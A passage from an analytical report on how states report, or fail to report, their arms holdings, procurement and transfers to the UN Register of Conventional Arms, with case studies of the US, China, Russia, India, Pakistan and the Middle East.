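| Armed drones | 478 | 498 | 90 | 18 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,070 | 924 | 21 | 0 |
| Warships | 280 | 291 | 8 | 8 |
| Missiles and launchers | 59,862 | 55,637 | 1,369 | 2,658 |

A rival can still learn from these totals how large each force is, and that the numbers of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles have fallen while the number of warships has risen slightly. A rival can also estimate how many ships have left the fleet. If the navy took delivery of eight ships in every year from 2018 to 2023, it gained 48, and since the fleet grew by only 11, it must have lost or retired about 37.

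The totals do not show which 37 ships left the fleet, or whether the new ones were more powerful. The number of armoured vehicles fell by more than a third, which could mean the army disposed of thousands of old troop carriers or that the counting rules changed. The missile figures may not be comparable, because the 2023 entry has a note that it includes shoulder-fired weapons and the 2017 entry has no such note.

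A total can also stay the same while a force improves. Canada's holdings for 2017 included 409 LAV 6.0 armoured vehicles and 141 older LAV IIIs that it planned to upgrade to the same standard. As Canada upgrades them, a list by type will show the change, but a single total will stay at 550.

A state that reports only "eight warships" leaves a worried neighbour to allow for eight powerful ones. If the state also reported the types, the neighbour could narrow the range of possible strength, usually by ruling out the upper end, which matters most for reassurance.

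### Later reports from the other three

The pattern thus holds for the United States up to 2023. More recent documents from Germany and Japan cover only transfers. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Information Exchange on Conventional Arms Transfers* (2024) still names the type of nearly everything Germany exported in 2023, such as 20 Marder infantry fighting vehicles sent to Ukraine. UNODA may reuse Japan's report for 2024 to the Arms Trade Treaty, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Report on Exports and Imports of Conventional Arms* (2025), for the register, so Japan has to send any data on holdings or procurement separately.

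The French evidence is less clear. The Secretary-General's index of July 2018 has no French entry for 2017, but Wezeman and colleagues describe a French report for that year, so it evidently arrived late. They found none for 2018. *Rapports et transparence*, a French statement to parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, lists the register among the reports France files every year. That is not true of 2018, but the statement is undated and may concern a later period.

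Neither the German nor the Japanese document provides evidence about missile stocks, so the evidence for a lasting pattern is limited to entries up to 2018 for those two countries and earlier entries for France. A change for 2024 would appear in the UN Secretary-General's July 2025 report.

### What the same governments publish at home

Secrecy is a weak explanation for the American totals, because the details are online. According to Wezeman and colleagues, US budget documents give exactly how many of each major weapon the government has requested funds for, and the navy's website lists its ships with their commissioning dates. Even missile purchases are published by type. An adversary would therefore learn nothing new from the UN form.

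France's reports to the register have generally described its land systems and aircraft but not its ships and missiles. National documents, such as the French Senate's annual review of spending on military equipment, contain most of the missing information about its procurement. The argument about endurance might explain why France leaves out missiles, but it does not explain why it leaves out ships. Secrecy also does not explain why France named the weapons it transferred in its report for 2016 but not in its report for 2017.

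Japan discloses much the same categories of arms at home as it does to the UN. The annex to the 2024 white paper from Japan's Ministry of Defense (2024) has tables of major ground systems, aircraft and ships, categories that Japan also describes to the register.

Domestic budget documents make up for missing reports on procurement much better than for missing reports on holdings, because purchases alone do not show how much a state holds. The documents also vary in quality. The Brussels research institute Bruegel (2025) built a public tracker of military procurement for Germany, the United Kingdom and Poland, but could include France only "with limitations". Governments can also become less open. The German Ministry of Defence has published a summary of its Military Strategy and Capability Profile but keeps both documents classified because of the threat from Russia.

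Still, the United Kingdom's example suggests that the United States could safely tell the UN more. The United Kingdom, a US ally, also has nuclear weapons, a large arms industry and several of the same adversaries, yet for 2017 it reported 66 Apache attack helicopters, with 50 in the forward fleet and 16 in storage.

The clearest evidence against secrecy as the explanation comes from the UN's system for reporting military spending. Since 1980 the UN has invited governments to report this spending each year. The United States stopped after its report for 2015, which had broken down procurement spending by type of equipment. It could have reported only a total instead. States already had that option when the United States stopped, and UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) still includes a single-figure form among the four it offers. Withholding the total from the UN cannot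 protect security, because Congress debates that number in public. Participation in the system has meanwhile recovered from 30 reports for 2018 to the 62 that UNODA counted in *Follow up on Resolutions and Decisions Adopted at the Previous Session* (2025).

### Explanations other than secrecy

The contact for the American report is in the State Department, and the German and Japanese transfer reports come from the foreign ministries. Diplomats therefore have to ask another ministry for the holdings data each year, which makes omissions easy. But this cannot be the main reason the United States omits types, because Germany and Japan divide the work in a similar way and still supply them. Whoever calculated that the United States had 3,612 combat aircraft must also have started from a list of aircraft, so the detail existed but was left out before the form reached the UN.

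The American export entries support the same conclusion. For Ukraine alone, the 2023 report lists armoured vehicles on eleven lines, including 105 M2 Bradleys. The State Department helps to run arms exports and has these details to hand, so it can describe the vehicles the United States gave Ukraine more precisely than those in the American army.

Another explanation is that the UN form has no domestic audience. Legislators read budget documents and can cut the budget, so a ministry that sent Congress or the French Senate a line reading "warships: 8" would soon face complaints. France also publishes a yearly report on arms exports for its parliament. Legislatures don't need the UN form because they already have better information. This accounts well for the contrast between what the United States publishes at home and what it sends to the UN. It does not explain Germany's and Japan's reporting,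 since their voters presumably care no more about the register than Americans do.

Low priority seems to be the explanation for incomplete reporting that fits the most facts. France sent its 2018 transfer data to the OSCE and to the Arms Trade Treaty, which legally requires a report, but sent nothing to the UN register, which is voluntary. The American entries for 2017 and 2023 have the same layout and the same gaps, as we would expect if officials update the previous year's form. Japan, which helped to found the register, reports more carefully. It told a treaty working group that it has consistently filed its annual treaty reports on time (Japan 2026). Germany also reports thoroughly but had no comparable founding role, so a diplomatic stake in the system cannot be the only reason for thorough reporting.

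All of this is inferred from the forms. Apart from Japan on missiles, none of the four governments has given a reason in the entries discussed here, and a deliberate American policy of sending only totals would look much the same as neglect. UNODA could investigate with little effort by filling in the types from US budget documents and asking the State Department to confirm them. Neglect would be the more likely explanation if the department agreed, and a deliberate policy if it refused.

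## China and Russia: transfers reported, stocks withheld

China and Russia tell the UN which weapons they export and import, but not which ones they hold or build for their own forces. When Wezeman and colleagues examined the record in 2020, Russia had reported transfers for every year since 1992 but had never reported holdings or national procurement, which are optional. China had stopped reporting for about a decade in a dispute over Taiwan, and was again reporting transfers but not holdings or procurement. Russia normally published a yearly overview of the weapons delivered to its forces, by category and sometimes by model. China published nothing comparable, so its own documents did not supply the missing information, whereas American and French ones do.

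Statements from late 2025 suggest that little has changed. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, states that China's routine reports to the register have made arms transfers more transparent. Its passage on conventional weapons does not mention holdings or national procurement. In October, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the register among the mechanisms in which China actively participates. Russia endorsed the register that month but announced no new kind of report, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025). Either government would probably have mentioned it if it had begun publishing its arsenal after three decades, but this is an inference from silence. The tables in the United Nations compilation of July 2025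 would show whether either country reported holdings or national procurement for 2024.

China and Russia do not disclose their stocks, and even their transfer reports have gaps. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, found that Russia left out as many as 15 MiG-29M fighters and a similar number of Ka-52 helicopters that it had delivered to Egypt, although the manufacturer and the Russian president's office had both reported the deliveries. China listed missile exports to Pakistan but entered the number as "Not declared". Wezeman and colleagues note that two Russian submarines and three Chinese frigates supplied to Algeria were also missing from the suppliers' reports.

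### China's case for choosing what to disclose

China explained its reasoning most fully in *Position of the Chinese Delegation on Transparency in Armaments* (1993), a paper for the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. China supported transparency as a way to build trust, provided it left every country's security "undiminished". It argued that the same measure can affect countries differently because they face different threats, so each should be free to choose the measures that suit it. It also argued that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should make deep cuts and take the lead in publishing information about their weapons and deployments. In China's view, this would make other countries feel safer and so create the conditions for universal transparency.

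This is a reasonable position for a weaker state, since a full inventory would show a stronger rival how much weaker that state is. But it no longer defends Chinese practice well, because China now has one of the world's largest armed forces and its own argument would put it among the countries that should publish early. The United States has also reported its holdings since the register began, though only as totals, and China has not followed. China could answer that it had asked for deep cuts as well as reporting, and that the cuts never came.

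The 2025 white paper makes a related argument about nuclear weapons. It says transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, and that openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value at present. Its main example is China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Rivals cannot check an intention, however, and a government can change its intentions much faster than its arsenal. Still, publishing the size of an arsenal without explaining the policy behind it can alarm rivals as easily as reassure them. The white paper applies this argument only to nuclear weapons, so it is an inference that the same thinking explains why China does not report its stocks of tanks and ships.

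China is more open about military spending. It has reported its spending to the UN every year since 2007, according to the State Council Information Office. Wezeman and colleagues found in 2020 that the latest report covered 2017, so the reports may have been running late. That report divided spending among personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, so a neighbour can tell roughly how much China is investing in weapons but not what it has bought.

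Some of the secrecy may come from how the Chinese government works. A 1998 SIPRI chapter on Chinese arms procurement described departments with separate confidentiality policies, which made the process as a whole hard to analyse. According to the chapter, some transparency could build confidence with China's neighbours, but China also had to protect confidential information.

### Russia's objection to a wider register

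In its October 2025 statement to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Russia gave a reason for its doubts about widening the register. It said others had used the register for purposes outside its scope, including to identify "parameters of arms embargoes", according to the United Nations transcript.

The sanctions on Iran illustrate what Russia may have had in mind. According to Wezeman and colleagues, from 2010 they banned Iran from importing any arms covered by the register. If the experts add a category to the register, a later embargo defined the same way would cover more weapons, and Russia, the second-largest arms exporter in 2013–17, could lose more sales. Russia did not say this explicitly, so the commercial motive is a guess.

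The embargo argument concerns which types of weapon the register covers. Asking states to report their holdings wouldn't change that list, so the argument doesn't explain why Russia withholds data on its own holdings. Russia also praised the register for helping to identify destabilising accumulations of weapons, and data on holdings would serve that purpose better than data on transfers.

China and Russia have discussed the register's two optional items, military holdings and national procurement, almost since it began. In March 1994 China submitted a four-page paper, *Position of the Chinese delegation on transparence in military holdings and procurement* (1994), and in August Russia submitted a single page, *International data exchange on military holdings and procurement through national production* (1994). They are therefore unlikely to have left these tables blank for three decades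 by oversight.

### Why a stock is more sensitive than a transfer

At least two governments know about every arms transfer between states, so neither can be sure of keeping it secret. Wezeman counted 306 export entries in the reports for 2017, of which 153 were to countries that had sent no report. Australia reported importing missiles from the United States but withheld the number, which the American report listed as four.

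Foreign suppliers may know how many weapons they delivered to a country, but not how many still work or how many the country built itself, so their records cannot confirm its total stock. Similarly, a foreign seller of AI chips knows what it shipped to China, but not how many chips Chinese firms have made or still have running.

A stock figure also reveals more than a transfer figure, especially in wartime. If it separates stored equipment from equipment in units, it shows how much a country has in reserve, and yearly figures can reveal losses. Suppose a country at war reports 3,000 tanks one January and 2,400 the next, having built 200 in between and imported or exported none. An enemy could work out that the country had lost or scrapped 800 tanks in a year.

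Governments have long feared that disclosing their arms would expose weakness. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes a 1932 British Admiralty memorandum on proposals for international arms inspections. The Admiralty wrote that British stocks of some war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only because other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers were worried about Germany, but they also feared that if the French saw how little Britain had, they would stop believing its promise to defend France against a German attack.

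States sometimes also hide strength. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a government may conceal a capability to keep an opponent from preparing a defence against it. A rival therefore cannot tell from an empty table whether a state has few weapons or many.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, built a general theory on this problem. In their model, one state (B) could arm in secret while another (A) watches it. They may strike a deal in which B does not arm and A gives it a better settlement of their disputes. B will keep the deal only if it stands to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future benefits, the condition is:

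*(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k*

The symbols mean:

- λ: the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given period
- τ: the chance that A detects the effort if it has not yet succeeded
- k: what the effort costs B
- G: what B gains from the new weapons, compared with its position if the deal collapses
- S: the value that the deal saves the two sides together, which is the most A can offer B for complying

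The bracket on the left is the total chance that A finds out, because A also learns of the weapons once B has them.

If λ = 0.2, G = 70, k = 2 and S = 20, the right-hand side is 12. A must then have at least a 60 percent chance of finding out, which requires τ to be at least 0.5. If B could arm a little faster (λ = 0.25), the required τ would rise to 0.7. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

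Openness also has a maximum, called the security requirement. The openness that helps A detect cheating may also show A where B's bases are or which of B's forces are weak. Above that maximum, A would gain more by using this knowledge against B than by keeping the deal. If the maximum in the example were 0.6, the two states could agree when λ was 0.2 but not when it was 0.25. If openness revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no maximum, and the model implies that the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

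The register differs from such a deal because it does not limit anyone's weapons. A state that declares its holdings receives no agreed concession to offset the risk of exposure. Its figures also do little to raise τ unless someone can check them, since a government arming in secret could leave the new weapons out. An honest state therefore reveals real information but gains only modest trust, which helps explain why reports of holdings come mostly from European states with little to fear from their neighbours.

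Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share reflects the size of the cases, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their British evidence is particularly good because officials and ministers were writing for one another. The only evidence on Chinese and Russian reporting is public statements, in which governments have good reason to present their motives favorably.

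### When disclosure would pay for China and Russia

On this theory, declaring a stock is worthwhile when a rival needs the information to be reassured, the figures reveal little else, and the rival offers something in return. An open society also risks less by declaring, because its rivals can already find much of the information in its newspapers and budgets.

China does badly on most of these conditions. It publishes little about its forces, so a rival would learn more from each new figure than from the same figure about US forces, and China would get nothing definite in return. But China accepts intrusive checks where the terms are different, which suggests that it does not reject disclosure in general. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the treaty banning chemical weapons, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office.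 That treaty binds the other parties too, an international body does the inspecting, and a civilian chemical plant contains fewer military secrets than a missile depot.

The war in Ukraine makes reporting holdings unusually risky for Russia's security, because yearly figures would help Ukraine and its supporters estimate Russian losses and reserves. The war may explain why Russia would not start reporting now, but not why it reported no holdings in the thirty years before the full-scale invasion. Secrecy also doesn't fully explain the missing procurement data, since Russia was publishing some of it at home.

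Both states have declared stocks under other arrangements. Russia gave figures for its forces in Europe under a treaty it left in 2023, and China has reported its civil plutonium.

Soviet history suggests that militaries may also oppose disclosure to hide their own failings. In the early 1980s Moscow rejected American proposals for inspections anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Drawing on memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, Coe and Vaynman report that when talks resumed in 1985, political leaders came to believe the military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. If Russian or Chinese officers have similar reasons today, their governments may be overestimating the harm disclosure would do, but there is no direct evidence of this.

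The same negotiations show that better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. The United States gave up its demand for unlimited access and proposed intrusive inspection of a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. The Soviet leadership had changed in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and Vaynman has since argued that domestic political change can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of her 2026 book.

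A trusted intermediary could also help. The register already offers something similar, because a state may ask the UN not to publish its figures. But the state must be confident that its rivals cannot obtain them. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, and a government that remembers this may doubt that the UN could keep its figures confidential.

### What rivals already know

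Much of what China and Russia withhold can hardly be secret from the United States, and withholding a number gives no protection against a rival that already knows it. Satellites photograph shipyards and airfields, and large warships were hard to hide even before satellites. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections because, as the Admiralty noted, it would soon hear of a new one under construction.

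This is convincing for ships and large aircraft, but much less so for missiles in depots, spare equipment and the condition of older weapons. In the 1930s, aerial photographs could help estimate how many aircraft an enemy had in service but revealed little about its reserves. Intelligence can also be badly wrong. In 2002, American agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, largely because they presumed it was good at hiding them, but Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

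China and Russia could therefore do as Japan does and report their ships and aircraft but not their missiles. This would reveal little that the United States does not already know. As far as the evidence shows, neither has done so, so they probably have other motives besides keeping the numbers from rivals.

China and Russia may also withhold their stocks because an official figure carries more weight than an estimate. Wezeman notes that most of the register's data is available elsewhere, and that its value lies largely in being an official government communication. Beijing or Moscow can dismiss a foreign estimate, but a neighbour can quote a declared total in a diplomatic protest or use it to justify its own purchases.

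China's dispute over Taiwan shows that official recording can matter a great deal even when the facts are public. The Chinese foreign ministry's *UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011) says that from 1996 "a particular member state" (the United States) included its arms sales to Taiwan in its reports. Deen (1998), writing for the news agency IPS, dated China's formal withdrawal to early November 1998 and quoted its delegate's argument that the register should cover only transfers between sovereign states. *Arms Control Today* wrote in 2007 that China had not taken part since 1997. The dates are consistent if China sent its last report in 1997, skipped the 1998 report and then announced its withdrawal.

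China objected to the listing of Taiwan in American reports because it thought this gave Taiwan legitimacy. In 2006 Washington agreed to leave Taiwan out of its future reports, and China resumed reporting in 2007. The register regained a major exporter but lost the American record of arms deliveries to Taiwan, where a build-up could be especially dangerous. China used arms control to protest about Taiwan again in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over weapons sales to the island, as the news agency AFP reported in *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

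A declaration of China's own holdings would raise no such question of sovereignty, but it would help foreign intelligence agencies check their estimates. Suppose American analysts estimate that China has 1,000 missiles of some type, and China declares 1,020. The analysts learn that their methods are sound and can rely on them more for weapons China has not declared. If China declares 2,000 instead, they know that either their methods or the declaration is wrong, and they will look for the other 1,000 missiles.

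## India and Pakistan: weapons built under licence disappear from the record

Most of India's Su-30MKIs, the country's most important fighter aircraft, never appeared in Indian or Russian reports to the register. Weapons that a country designs and builds entirely at home do not appear in transfer records. But the Su-30MKI should, because it is a Russian design that India bought partly as finished aircraft and partly for assembly at home, so both governments know about it.

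### How a licence-built weapon drops out

Licensed production, in which a country builds a foreign-designed weapon at home, often develops in stages. The supplier first delivers complete weapons, then full kits of parts for the buyer to assemble. Later the buyer makes more of the parts itself and imports the rest. If the weapon is an aircraft, for example, the air force receives the same model throughout, but the country's imports change from whole aircraft to parts.

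The register records transfers of complete equipment only. According to a guidance booklet from about 2001, which UNODA keeps online, governments were not supposed to report components for assembly, co-production or upgrades. Kits "need not be reported as a transfer" either, though a state could report them if it made clear that they were kits. The importing state could instead report the assembled weapon as national procurement. Reporting national procurement is also optional, so the exporter and importer can both follow the guidance and leave the weapon out.

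If the buyer exports the finished weapon, however, it should report the export, even if the weapon contains imported parts. An aircraft sold abroad therefore belongs in the register's main tables, while an identical one from the same factory that joins the home air force may not appear anywhere.

It is reasonable to leave out components, because an aircraft has thousands of them, many are spares, and readers could not work out from a count of parts how many aircraft were built. Full kits are different, since one kit makes one aircraft and the supplier knows how many it sent. Asking states to report kits would put some of the missing aircraft on record with little extra work, but it would stop working as the buyer made more of the parts itself.

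The choice of where to report kits can also lead to double counting. If a supplier reports 40 kits as exports and the buyer reports the 40 finished aircraft as national procurement, a reader who adds the two entries will count 80 aircraft, unless the supplier has marked its entry as kits. UNODA's form for national procurement has no column for the country of origin, so a reader may not be able to spot the overlap from the buyer's entry.

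The Arms Trade Treaty has a similar weakness. At a treaty meeting in March 2026, the campaign coalition Control Arms called the regulation of parts and components one of the "most overlooked weaknesses" in how states apply the treaty. Control Arms' *Parts and Components* (2026) points out that parts can go into new weapons and can keep old ones working long after delivery.

### The Su-30MKI in numbers

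India acquired about 252 Su-30MKIs between 2002 and 2018, according to Wezeman and colleagues. Over the same period, India reported importing 72 of them and Russia reported exporting 52.

| Record | Aircraft | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI's count | about 252 | – | – |
| India's import reports | 72 | 180 | 71% |
| Russia's export reports | 52 | 200 | 79% |

India's own reports thus omit about five in seven of the aircraft, and Russia's omit about four in five. India's reports show it adding roughly four Su-30MKIs a year over the 17 years, when it actually added about fifteen a year. Together, the two countries' reports would cover only 124 aircraft, just under half the total, even if no aircraft appeared in both, and many presumably do.

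Wezeman and colleagues think local production is "probably" the reason for the gap, since India assembled or partly produced most of the 252 aircraft. This is uncertain because neither government has explained its figures in the reports, and local production does not account for the whole discrepancy. India reported importing 20 more aircraft than Russia reported exporting, although both were supposed to count complete aircraft delivered from Russia to India.

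According to the United Nations report of 2003, that year's expert group had noticed mismatches of this kind and suggested that an important reason could be the lack of a common definition of a transfer, which led governments to disagree about whether and when one had taken place. Disagreements about timing should mostly cancel out over 17 years, because an aircraft missing from one year's report would appear in the next. Russia may have left some aircraft out, as it did with fighters for Egypt, or India may have counted some kits as imports. Either would explain the 20, but little of the other 180.

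The figure of 252 is an estimate from outside the two governments. SIPRI can make such estimates because its own register of the arms trade has long included licensed production. Its study of the UN register's first year already had an annex covering both the arms trade and licensed production for 1992. A rival with an intelligence service can presumably count at least as well. But there is no official Indian figure that Pakistan or China could cite and ask about.

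By 2020 India had never reported its national procurement or its holdings. The missing aircraft could have appeared in a report of national procurement. Reporting holdings would have been even simpler, because a count of the aircraft in service includes them however they were built. The stock identity would then have shown that far more aircraft had been added than the import reports accounted for.

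The Su-30MKI is only part of what is missing. Weapons that India assembles from kits, builds under licence or designs itself make up most of its arms procurement. Its import reports, which it has sent for most years and usually with some detail about types, therefore cover the smaller part. India publishes fairly detailed information about its purchases at home, but this is spread over several documents, and Wezeman and colleagues found no standard yearly overview by number and type.

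### Pakistan and the Emirati corvettes

Pakistan reported its arms transfers almost every year until 2015, but never its holdings or national procurement. Suppliers' reports could cover the complete weapons it imported. But Pakistan increasingly produces weapons under licence, and the states that supply the technology and components generally do not report them. Wezeman and colleagues found that suppliers' reports had gradually become less informative about Pakistan as a result.

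They give no total for Pakistan comparable to the 252 Indian fighters, so the size of this gap is unknown. The yearbooks of Pakistan's Ministry of Defence Production provide some of the missing details for selected major arms. Readers have to rely on the ministry's selection, and no foreign government's report provides a check on it.

The United Arab Emirates is a more extreme case. Between 2011 and 2017 it assembled six corvettes (small warships) from components supplied by several European states. Wezeman and colleagues could not trace any of them to a report in the register.

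The Emirates has never reported to the register, but its suppliers could have left the ships out in good faith, since they exported only parts. UNODA's booklet makes the final exporter responsible for reporting a weapon that several countries produce together, and these ships had no final exporter because they stayed where they were assembled. If a supplier had shipped missile launchers separately, it should have listed them as launchers, and the register would have shown the launchers without the ship.

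### What a transfers-only register sees as home production grows

India reported throughout, Pakistan stopped reporting, and the Emirates never started. Better participation would not have closed the gap, because the rules allowed even complete, punctual reports to omit the weapons.

Licensed production may distort trends more than totals. A hypothetical state might at first import 20 complete fighters a year, later acquire 24 a year, half of them complete and half as kits, and finally acquire 28 a year, all assembled at home. Its imports in the register would fall from 20 to 12 to 0, while its yearly acquisitions rose by 40 percent. By then, if it imported no other major weapons, it could accurately send the UN a nil return every year. A neighbour reading only the transfer data would think the build-up had ended. A record of chip imports would omit AI chips made at home in the same way.

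The complaint that the register treats importers more harshly than producers applies less to states that assemble weapons from foreign kits. These states still depend on their suppliers, but they get much of the privacy of countries that design their own weapons. In principle, an importer could get that privacy just by moving final assembly to its own territory. Nothing suggests that India, Pakistan or the Emirates chose local assembly to avoid reporting, and jobs, skills and independence from suppliers are more obvious motives. But the incentive exists, and a stronger request for transfer data would slightly strengthen it.

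### What India and Pakistan have told other governments

India supports the register and has often explained its views on transparency, but always in terms of transfers. Its representative told the Conference on Disarmament in August 2006 that transparency had so far been understood in the "limited context" of reporting on transfers, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Debates Transparency in Armaments* (2006). He suggested that reporting on defence spending could also build confidence, but did not call for states to report their holdings. But Wezeman and colleagues found in 2020 that India had sent the UN no spending report for any year after 2014.

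India's later statements repeat two conditions. All states should agree on transparency measures together, and the measures must not restrict a state's right to "acquire or produce arms" for its defence. India (2022) set out both after a General Assembly committee voted on that year's transparency resolution. India (2025) repeated them in Geneva in February 2025 and described the register as a way for countries to report their international transfers. The second condition is a weak argument against reporting national procurement, since a government can report what it builds without building any less. The first is a bigger obstacle, because a state that declared its holdings alone would be acting without the others' agreement.

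India also chaired the 2022 expert group. That group produced reference forms for reporting both holdings and national procurement, according to a United Nations record of the committee's debate. A lack of awareness or of a suitable form therefore cannot explain why India leaves out these optional items.

In October 2025, Pakistan (2025) told the same committee that it had proposed a balance of conventional forces and arms control in its region, but it did not mention the register. A negotiated balance would presumably require each side to know what the other held, so the proposal could lead to an exchange of stock data. India (2025) rejected the idea the next month, calling a regional balance of defence capabilities "unrealistic and unacceptable" because states' security concerns extend beyond their own region. India did not name China, but it has border disputes with both China and Pakistan,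 and any figure it published to reassure one of them would also be available to the other.

Neither government is known to have officially explained why it does not report its holdings, or to have officially offered to start. India's two conditions and Pakistan's proposal come closest, but they concern arms control or transparency in general.

### The lists exchanged every January

India and Pakistan do exchange one kind of sensitive information every year. Under an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, each promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January each gives the other the latitude and longitude of its own. The agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), covers reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and stores with significant quantities of radioactive material, but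 does not provide for inspections.

India and Pakistan last exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, only eight months after fighting each other. Pakistani officials gave their list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad, and Indian officials gave theirs to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). The Indian broadcaster News On AIR reported in *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) that this was the 35th consecutive exchange. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only instrument between the two countries that both have "unfailingly" carried out.

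This record contrasts with their empty tables for holdings, but the two disclosures have little in common. The lists give locations and no quantities. *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the agreement does not require detailed disclosure of nuclear activities. A rival learns where a reactor stands, which satellite images may already have shown, but not how much material it has produced or how many warheads the country has. Holdings data would give the size of a force without its location.

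The format also helps, because with two parties and a fixed date, each government knows the same day if the other has failed to deliver and can hold back its own list. By contrast, a country that leaves its holdings out of the register is one of well over a hundred, and no other government is waiting for its figures.

Each side also has a reason to tell the other where its reactors are. It wants them spared, and a strike on one could spread radioactive material across a region that both countries share. The pledge covers any nuclear installation, listed or not, but an attacker could more easily claim not to have known about one that was missing from the list. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a University of Maryland study based partly on declassified documents and interviews, found that both states had complied in peace and in conflict, and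 that the agreement balanced reassurance and deterrence.

Both governments announce the exchanges but do not publish the lists, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they are. The Stanley Center writes only that the two countries exchange the coordinates of "at least a set" of their facilities. Thirty-five exchanges show that both governments value the routine, but not that either has listed everything. Each government gives its list to the one government most likely to use it in an attack and withholds it from everyone else, so a wish to hide things from an enemy does not always prevent disclosure.

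The agreement has succeeded for more than three decades, but it has been hard to extend. India has repeatedly proposed adding civilian and economic targets to the pledge, and Pakistan has refused each time, according to NTI. An exchange of tank and aircraft numbers could use the same two-party format, fixed date and secrecy. It could not offer the same protection from attack, because each side would expect to destroy the other's tanks and combat aircraft in a war and is unlikely to promise to spare them.

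## Egypt, Israel and the Gulf states: refusing a register that leaves out nuclear weapons

Russia is wary of widening the register, but the Arab states complain that it is too narrow because it reveals their arms imports but leaves out nuclear weapons. The complaint is mainly about Israel, which has a large arms industry and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, though it has never acknowledged them. Most of its Arab neighbours import their major weapons.

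The dispute dates from the register's creation. Chalmers and Greene (1994), two researchers at the University of Bradford, recall that the first proposal, in 1991, was for a "Register of International Arms Transfers". Many importing states objected that this left out holdings and domestic production, and the sponsors changed both the name and the proposal. The new name referred to "conventional arms", but the register still requested data only on transfers.

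### What the Arab states ask for

The 22 members of the League of Arab States often speak at the UN through a single delegate, as the Arab Group. Libya stated the group's demand most precisely in October 2001, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 20th meeting* (2001). Libya regretted that the expert groups had not extended the register to "the possession of military hardware, domestically manufactured or internationally acquired". It also wanted the register to cover advanced weapons and weapons of mass destruction, especially nuclear ones. Egypt made nearly the same case on the League's behalf four years later, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd meeting* (2005).

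Morocco's statement for the group in November 2025 was much shorter. It argued that transparency should apply to every kind of weapon, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025).

| Should the register cover it? | Libya, 2001 | Egypt, 2005 | Morocco, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Yes, imported or home-made | Yes ("national military warehouses") | Not mentioned |
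| Yearly national procurement | Not mentioned separately | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Advanced military technology | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Israel named in the statement* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* |

The two earlier statements are therefore requests for data on holdings, not for the national procurement data that the 2000 and 2016 expert groups discussed. Granting the request would reveal the Arab states' arsenals as well as Israel's.

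The terms are vague. Libya wanted transparency to be "balanced, global and non-discriminatory", but none of the three speakers explained whether states should be invited, requested or obliged to supply the new data. They also did not say whether a nuclear entry would count warheads, missiles or bomb material, or who would check it.

The demand to include nuclear weapons also depends on the demand to include holdings. States don't sell each other nuclear warheads, so a nuclear category in the transfer tables would stay empty even if every government reported honestly. Israel's arsenal would appear only if the register covered what states possess. Morocco's shorter 2025 version of the demand, taken literally, would therefore not bring that arsenal into the register.

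Libya and Egypt both cited resolution 46/36 L, which founded the register. The resolution is a good argument for including holdings, which the drafters had expected to add early, but a weaker one for including nuclear weapons, since it set up a register of conventional arms. Including nuclear weapons would also affect many countries besides Israel, among them the five nuclear powers recognised by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, each of which had a veto in the 2016 expert group.

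### How lopsided is the register in the Middle East?

Syria told the committee in 2001 that Israeli transparency covered "only a small portion" of what Israel had. This is the general complaint that the register discriminates between importers and producers, except that here the producer also has nuclear weapons.

The imbalance is real, but for some weapons it is smaller than Syria implied. Israel buys its main combat aircraft from the United States, whose export reports usually describe the weapons, so outsiders can follow these purchases about as well as Saudi Arabia's. The imbalance is greatest for the tanks and missiles that Israel makes itself.

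Nuclear weapons may also make conventional data less useful to one side than to the other. If Israel could threaten to use a nuclear weapon against an invading army, Egypt would learn little about how a major war would end from the number of tanks Israel has, while Israel would still find Egypt's tank numbers useful. This is probably what the Arab Group means when it complains of a lack of "qualitative balance" in the region.

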